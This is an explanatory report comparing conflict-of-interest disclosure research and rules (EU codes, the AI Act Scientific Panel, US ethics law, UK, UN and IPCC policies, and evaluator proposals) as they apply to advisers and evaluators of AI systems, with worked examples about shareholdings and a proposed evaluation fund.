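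Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French family doctors summaries of real trials. Disclosing both the funder and the researchers' conflicts lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. But the study was designed to detect only a large effect, and its results are consistent with a true drop of as much as 1.3 points.

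Journal reviewers seem to have the same difficulty. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at an emergency-medicine journal, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. Some reviewers saw the authors' full disclosures and others did not. Papers whose authors had conflicts scored an average of 2.96 out of 5 with disclosure and 2.85 without it, so disclosure didn't produce a clear penalty.

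The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and believed they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked them what score they would have given in the other group, their answers nearly matched their real scores. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidance on how to account for conflicts. They may also have judged the methods directly and seen no reason to change the score.

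### What makes disclosure more likely to help

The experiments suggest that disclosure works best when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest and know before accepting it that they will have to disclose it. If an adviser learns about the requirement only after signing a contract with a company, it can't deter them from signing.

When the conflict is unavoidable, whether disclosure works depends more on the reader. Cain expects disclosure to help people who receive similar advice often and know how much to discount it, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies. The results from doctors and reviewers suggest that professional experience alone isn't enough.

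Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real advisers may sincerely believe what they say, for example because they have absorbed a former employer's views, and a reader looking for signs of dishonesty would then find none. This criticism applies less to Sah and Loewenstein's result, which came mainly from advisers refusing conflicts of interest.

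A second opinion may help more than a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discount biased advice too little, and that showing them unbiased advice alongside it is one remedy. Robertson, in *Biased Advice*, also favours second opinions, which a government could require or subsidise.

Disclosure may also change how much evidence an adviser shares. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that forcing advisers to reveal their motives does not always lead them to reveal more about a product. The effect depends on how the buyer's willingness to buy changes as the product looks better. Advisers to a safety body who had to disclose all their ties could therefore give a less complete account of the tests.

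### A parent reading a rating and an official reading advice

None of these experiments involved AI safety bodies, so applying them to AI is inference.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's home page says that some AI companies help to fund it, but a parent who reads this has no good way to decide how much to discount the institute's ratings. Even the direction of any bias is unclear, since favouritism would make a funder's product look too safe but could make a competitor's look too dangerous. A parent who distrusted all the ratings might ignore an accurate warning.

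The parent can at least decide in private, so they should feel little pressure to please the institute. A greater danger may be that the disclosure makes the institute look more expert, because it seems to know the companies well. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found this effect among blog readers, although it was weaker when they stopped to think about the disclosure. Showing the institute's rating next to one from a tester that takes no money from AI companies would probably help parents more than a longer funding statement.

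An official who reads a panel's advice may deal with the same advisers for years and learn which ones tend to favour industry. But they would learn slowly, because nobody can announce the true risk of an AI model a week later, as the experimenters announced the price of a house.

The official may also know the advisers personally and feel awkward about rejecting their advice. Disclosure would probably work better if the panel's staff sent a written list of ties before the meeting, instead of each adviser announcing them in person, and if the official decided after the advisers had left. The official would also need instructions on what to do with the list, such as getting an independent review of any recommendation that would benefit a company with ties to the advisers who supported it.

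## What the rules require people to disclose or avoid

Almost none of the rules that could cover an AI safety adviser would exclude someone just for having worked at an AI company. The rules differ more in how they treat shareholdings and how much outsiders can see. Some are laws with criminal penalties, while others are proposals from people who evaluate AI systems, and these are not binding unless a contract or law adopts them.

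### The European Commission's rules

The most detailed disclosure rules cover European commissioners. The code of conduct that the European Commission (2018) adopted requires them to declare every investment worth more than €10,000, any smaller one that could create a conflict of interest, their spouse's or partner's job, and the posts they have held in the past ten years. The Commission publishes these declarations and still lists the 2018 code as the latest version.

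A commissioner with a conflict has to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. The president can also give the file to a colleague. If the conflict comes from an investment, the president can ask the commissioner to sell it or put it in a blind trust, where an independent manager controls it.

For two years after leaving, former commissioners must give two months' notice of any new professional activity, and they may not lobby the Commission on matters from their old portfolio. The period is three years for a former president, so von der Leyen's would end in late 2032 if she serves until late 2029. The code exempts unpaid work only if it has no link with the EU's activities and involves no lobbying, so unpaid advice on the EU's AI policy might not qualify. It is less clear whether reading a few drafts counts as a professional activity, because the code defines the term only as "any professional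 activity" other than those it exempts.

The Court of Justice can take away a former commissioner's pension for a serious breach. In 2006 it found that a former commissioner, Édith Cresson, had favoured an acquaintance while in office, but it let her keep her full pension. The Commission can issue a reprimand for less serious breaches, though AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, doubted that this would deter anyone.

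Snabe comes under separate rules for special advisers, who work for the Commission part-time and can keep their outside jobs. They work about 25 days a year on average, paid or unpaid, according to the European Commission (2026). The two co-chairs of von der Leyen's panel on child safety online were also special advisers.

Each adviser signs a declaration that their other activities create no conflict. The European Ombudsman noted in an inquiry that began in 2016 that advisers also promise not to deal with any matter in which a family or financial interest could impair their independence, so the promise covers shareholdings. The commissioner who wants the adviser, or the head of that commissioner's private office, also signs an assurance. The personnel department then checks the papers, and the commissioners decide together.

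The Commission distinguishes between "theoretical" and "specific" links. In its example, an adviser who sits on a food company's supervisory board could advise on simplifying tax rules in general, even though the company would probably benefit. The same adviser would have a conflict of interest if they advised on the VAT rate for food companies. The Ombudsman agreed, provided that the adviser's papers expressly ruled out the second kind of advice.

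This distinction is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement. Simpler AI rules for all of industry would presumably count as a theoretical link to Siemens, while simpler rules for AI in factory machines might count as a specific one. The Ombudsman also found that the Commission could not explain how it viewed an adviser who chaired a supervisory board in the field they advised on, as Snabe does.

Outsiders cannot see how the Commission assessed Snabe for conflicts of interest. *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Commission declined to release documents from the assessment, citing privacy. The Commission publishes advisers' signed statements and CVs, but in an earlier case it withheld the fuller declaration of outside activities.

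That case concerned Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament who advised the consumer commissioner, Meglena Kuneva, while also doing paid work for companies such as Microsoft and Pfizer. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had nominated him in 2007 without first obtaining a declaration that he had no conflict of interest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Is Pat Cox 'too special' to follow the rules?*, the Commission argued that its health and consumer department's rules for outside experts, under which they should be free from financial self-interest, did not apply to him.

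### The AI Act's Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets stricter rules for the Scientific Panel. During their two-year terms, its experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest, their own or their close family's, that someone could reasonably think compromises them. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

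The regulation sets no look-back period for experts' past jobs and no cooling-off period after they serve. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is one of the 60 experts on the European Commission's list. The regulation also does not expressly forbid experts from owning shares, though they would have to declare them.

An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest, but the final text narrowed this to independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Commission considers any remaining conflicts when it chooses experts for each task.

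The panel's size offers some protection against a compromised expert. A formal alert about a dangerous model needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so one expert could hardly force or block it. But the Commission can give a task to just one lead expert and two contributors, and in a group that small, one person's view of which risks matter could easily determine what the other 57 experts read.

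The ban on contracts covers an expert's own contracts but has no provision for those held by the expert's employer. Some panel members work for organisations that test models in partnership with AI companies. Such an expert would probably have to declare the relationship, and the Commission would then decide whether it mattered for a given task.

### American criminal law and advisory committees

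American conflict-of-interest law is narrower than the EU's codes but has much heavier penalties. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking a substantial part in a matter that affects their financial interests. The ban extends to the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job. It applies to temporary and unpaid officials too. A deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison.

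The ban has exceptions. An official can usually work on a matter that involves a particular company despite owning up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares affected by it. The government can also grant a waiver if the interest seems too small to affect the official's work, the reasoning behind Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver. The test is more generous for members of advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

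Section 208 has no provision on former employers. A separate ethics rule, which carries no criminal penalties, generally requires officials to stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency approves.

After officials leave government, Section 207 permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on substantially. It also bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, or two years for the most senior. Because these rules restrict contact with the government rather than employment, the head of a federal AI institute could join an AI company the day after leaving and advise it on what the institute looks for, as long as someone else handled contact with the institute and the advice revealed no confidential information.

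The Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates committees rather than their individual members. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and most meetings and records to be open to the public. But it sets no formula for balance and no penalty for a member with a conflict of interest. Members who officially represent an industry are not government employees, so section 208 does not apply to them. A company's chief executive who represents the industry may therefore face fewer restrictions than a professor who owns a few shares and serves as an independent expert.

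### Britain after its appointments watchdog closed

Britain closed ACOBA in October 2025, the same month its letters on Sunak's two jobs came out. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior officials and political advisers. Both groups must still seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving, and ministers still face a two-year ban on lobbying the government.

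The main change is that the government now asks former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay, which is about £17,000 for a cabinet minister. ACOBA could only criticise people who ignored its advice. Someone who broke the rules by taking a job paying £200,000 a year would earn the £17,000 back in about a month. Embarrassment is probably still the larger deterrent, and it works better on people who hope to return to public life.

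### The UN's AI panel and the climate panel

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, but the founding resolution leaves out most of the relevant details, such as a limit on shareholdings or a look-back period.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has had a fuller policy since 2011. It covers the panel's leaders, the main authors of its reports and the editors who oversee the review of drafts. It defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Under the policy, a scientist who holds a strong view but does not stand to gain from it may be biased but has no conflict, and the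 panel should balance strong views by choosing teams whose members disagree.

This distinction would help an AI body, where people often accuse each other of being captured by an ideology. But it doesn't settle every case, because a researcher whose reputation rests on a particular risk gains if governments take that risk seriously. Unlike the AI Act's panel, the IPCC keeps its disclosure forms confidential, so outsiders have to trust the people who read them.

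### What evaluators propose for themselves

Four documents set out rules for the outside organisations that test AI companies. The first is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says it sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and transparent methods. The paper points out that AEF-1 assumes evaluators already have access, so it does not help those whom a company has turned away.

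Under AEF-1, anyone who holds direct equity in a company, or whose immediate family does, should also not take part in evaluating it (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Direct equity means shares in the company itself, not those held through a pension fund.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes barring the people who lead an audit from holding direct equity in the audited company and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. It would also require auditing organisations to disclose financial relationships, and would set cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. It calls for standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

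Financial ties other than shares also matter. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* lists both bonuses linked to an AI company's performance and reliance on regular contracts from one company. An evaluator with no shares could still go out of business if its only client left.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) covers evaluators who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. The evaluation group METR tried this arrangement in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. The paper proposes that these evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that were merely unflattering.

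They also suggest cooling-off periods to stop an evaluator from taking the company's secrets straight to another employer. The usual purpose of such periods is to discourage leniency toward a possible future employer. A clause that named only the company's rivals could make leniency more tempting, because the assessed company would be the only AI developer the evaluator was free to join. A clause that also covered the assessed company would serve both purposes.

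Kalkar and colleagues focus on independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. California created a way to designate such bodies in September 2026. In addition to AEF-1's rule on shares, Kalkar and colleagues would bar these organisations from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law similarly limits financial auditors, because an auditor who earns more from consulting than from auditing has a reason to keep the client happy.

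### The rules compared

| Rules | Who is covered | Interests that count | Look-back and cooling-off | Public declarations? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU commissioners' code | Commissioners; some duties continue after office | Investments over €10,000, other possible conflicts, past posts, family interests | 10 years back; 2 years after office, 3 for a president | Yes | Reprimand, resignation or loss of pension |
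| EU special advisers | Part-time advisers, paid or unpaid | Outside work; family and financial interests | No fixed period | Partly | The Commission can end the appointment |
| AI Act Scientific Panel | Up to 60 experts | No jobs or contracts with AI providers; other interests declared | None beyond the term | Yes | Dismissal |
| US sections 207 and 208 | Federal officials, including temporary ones | Finances of the official, close family, and current or prospective employers | 1 year back under a separate ethics rule; limits on contact afterwards | For top officials; many temporary ones file confidentially | Fines or prison |
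| US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Committees | Balance of viewpoints | None | Most meetings and records are open | No personal penalty |
| British appointment rules | Former ministers, senior officials and political advisers | New jobs | 2 years after office | Advice appears once the person takes the job | Ex-ministers may have to repay severance |
| UN AI panel | 40 members | Conflicts of interest in general | None specified | Not specified | Not specified |
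| IPCC | Leaders, main authors and review editors | Current professional, financial and other interests | None | No | Loss of the role if nothing resolves the conflict |
| AEF-1 share rule | People evaluating a company | Direct equity, including immediate family's | None | Not part of this rule | No legal penalty |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors of AI companies | Direct equity and other financial relationships | Cooling-off in both directions | Disclosure is mandatory | Possible loss of accreditation |
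| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators inside AI companies | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | Cooling-off by contract | Public reports on findings | Depends on the contract |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Verification organisations and their staff | Direct equity; selling advice to companies they evaluate | None | Mainly to the oversight body | Possible loss of licence |

The last three rows are proposals, and AEF-1 is voluntary. Among the binding rules, only the commissioners' code has a look-back period of more than a year, and it covers the people least likely to evaluate an AI model themselves.

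### An adviser with $400,000 of shares

Suppose an unpaid adviser left a technology platform 14 months ago and still holds $400,000 of its publicly traded shares. A safety body asks the adviser to help rate the platform's chatbot. If a harsh rating cut the share price by 2%, the adviser would lose $8,000.

If the body were a federal committee and the adviser a temporary official, section 208 would apply. The holding is far above the $15,000 limit, so the adviser would have to recuse themselves, sell most of the shares or get a waiver. The adviser's old job would not matter much by itself, because it ended more than a year ago.

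Selling may be expensive. If $300,000 of the holding were profit and the tax rate were 20%, the unpaid adviser would owe $60,000. American law lets permanent officials defer this tax when they have to sell for ethical reasons, but temporary officials cannot. Most people would probably rather step aside than sell.

On the AI Act's panel, the adviser would have to disclose the shares in a public declaration. The Commission would then decide whether to use the adviser for this task, and would presumably choose somebody else. No rule would require the adviser to sell the shares, and the adviser could stay on the panel and work on other companies' models.

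Under AEF-1, the adviser steps out of this evaluation. Brundage and colleagues' proposal would bar someone leading the audit from holding the shares, but this adviser was only asked to help, so disclosure would be enough. The proposal's cooling-off period could still exclude the adviser if it lasted two years, but not if it lasted one.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's policy on advisers, as announced, would require nothing, because it covers neither past jobs nor shares.

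Small changes to the facts produce quite different answers:

| Change to the case | US federal rules | AI Act panel | AEF-1 share rule | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser sells all the shares | Can take part | The Commission decides | Can take part | Can take part after any cooling-off period |
| The adviser keeps $10,000 of shares | Can take part | Declares them; the Commission decides | Steps out | Discloses them, or sells them to lead the audit |
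| The adviser gives all the shares to a spouse | Steps out or gets a waiver | Declares them; the Commission decides | Steps out | Depends on whether family shares count |
| The adviser left 11 months ago and sold all the shares | Steps out unless the agency approves | The Commission decides | Can take part | Probably still in the cooling-off period |

AEF-1's rule is easy to apply, but it treats $10,000 of shares the same as $400,000. A 2% fall in the share price would cost the smaller shareholder $200, which is unlikely to sway many people's judgment about whether a chatbot is dangerous. The American threshold distinguishes better between small and large holdings. But a threshold can lead to disputes about what shares are worth, especially if they aren't publicly traded.

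The evaluators' rules on shares cover only the company under evaluation. The adviser could sit out the rating of the platform's chatbot and then help to rate its closest competitor, where a harsh rating might raise the value of the adviser's shares. Section 208 could cover this if the effect on the platform were direct and predictable, and the AI Act's panel could cover it through the declaration. An evaluator could fix this by extending its rule to shares in competitors of the company under test.

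### Why the rules let people with past ties take part

The Ombudsman warned against "simplistic assumptions" about advisers who work in the field on which they advise. An academic who does a little consulting in the field is unlikely to have a conflict, and even a company's employee may advise on something that does not affect the company. Advisers also don't make the final decision. The Ombudsman considered it disproportionate to exclude someone from giving general advice because their company might benefit along with everyone else.

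The evaluators' main reason is a shortage of people. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems. Kalkar and colleagues say the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't yet exist. Suppose 200 people in the world could competently test a model for a certain danger, and 120 of them had worked for a leading AI company in the past five years. A five-year look-back would exclude those 120 and leave 80, many of whom would know less about how companies train and monitor their newest models.

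One objection is that the people who assess a conflict of interest often want the appointment to go ahead. The commissioner who chose the adviser, or a close aide, signs the assurance that the adviser has no conflict. The Ombudsman insisted that the Commission examine the facts instead of relying on the adviser's assessment, and suggested a table of examples to make the Commission's decisions more consistent. Publishing the reasoning behind those decisions would also help, but the Snabe case suggests the Commission is reluctant to do so.

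A past job can also matter because someone who left a company 14 months ago may hope to go back. Only Brundage and colleagues' two-way cooling-off period would address this directly. Section 208 covers an official who is already negotiating for a job, but not one who plans to start negotiating later.

Kalkar and colleagues also object that rules about money miss political and ideological conflicts, though they admit that nobody knows how to measure these. They think current plans for verification concentrate too much on the leading AI companies and catastrophic risks, and not enough on everyday uses such as screening job applicants. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate everyday AI, which would get more work if the group's argument were accepted. This doesn't make them wrong, but it illustrates how hard it would be to find an expert with no stake in what a safety body studies.

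### Costs and enforcement

Disclosure is the remedy that takes the least work. An adviser might complete a form in an afternoon, and a journalist could compare all 60 of the Scientific Panel's declarations with the experts' CVs in a few days. When the forms are confidential, only an ethics office can catch a false one. Disclosure can backfire, as the experiments with coins and dice games showed, but the panel asks for the declaration with the application, so a candidate has time to give up a consulting contract before joining.

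Recusal excludes advisers from more work as their ties multiply. If a body rates five companies equally often, an adviser with shares in one of them misses a fifth of the ratings, and an adviser with shares in three misses most of them. When the body sets a standard for all five, either adviser would have to miss the whole discussion. The minutes can show whether an adviser left the room, but nobody can check what they said in private conversations. The commissioners' code at least extends recusal to discussions, and an AI body could copy this at no cost.

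A ban on advisers who currently work at AI companies is easy to enforce, since employment is hard to hide. Banning looser ties is harder, because somebody has to decide whether a company grant to a university laboratory counts as one. Exclusions also remove expertise, which affects small bodies most. A panel of 60 can replace an expert from its reserve list, but a nonprofit with six advisers might lose the only one who has built a large AI system.

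None of these remedies helps when the company under evaluation pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

Their remedy is a law that would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund and have a separate administrator choose the evaluator for each job. A company could not pick its own evaluator, but could object to one that was unqualified or had a documented conflict of interest. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. It would not pay extra for finding more failures, since that would reward exaggeration.

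Each part of this has a precedent. US drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and US public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. The voluntary versions are weaker. Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds its Oversight Board, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding money. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no single funder be essential to any evaluator and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. Both measures would help even without a law.

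A compulsory fund would be the most expensive of these remedies to set up, because it would need legislation, an administrator, a committee to assign the work and somebody to audit the accounts. It would then be fairly easy to enforce, because a missing payment is obvious. Lawmakers have not yet gone this far. California's law does not require developers to use the verification bodies it designates. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but each developer hires its own auditor.

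A fund would also shift power to whoever appoints its administrator. After the White House removed the head of the American testing centre in four days, an evaluator might reasonably fear political pressure more than displeasing a client. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could sit outside government. The fund would not address evaluators' own shares or their hopes of a job, so they would still need rules on both.
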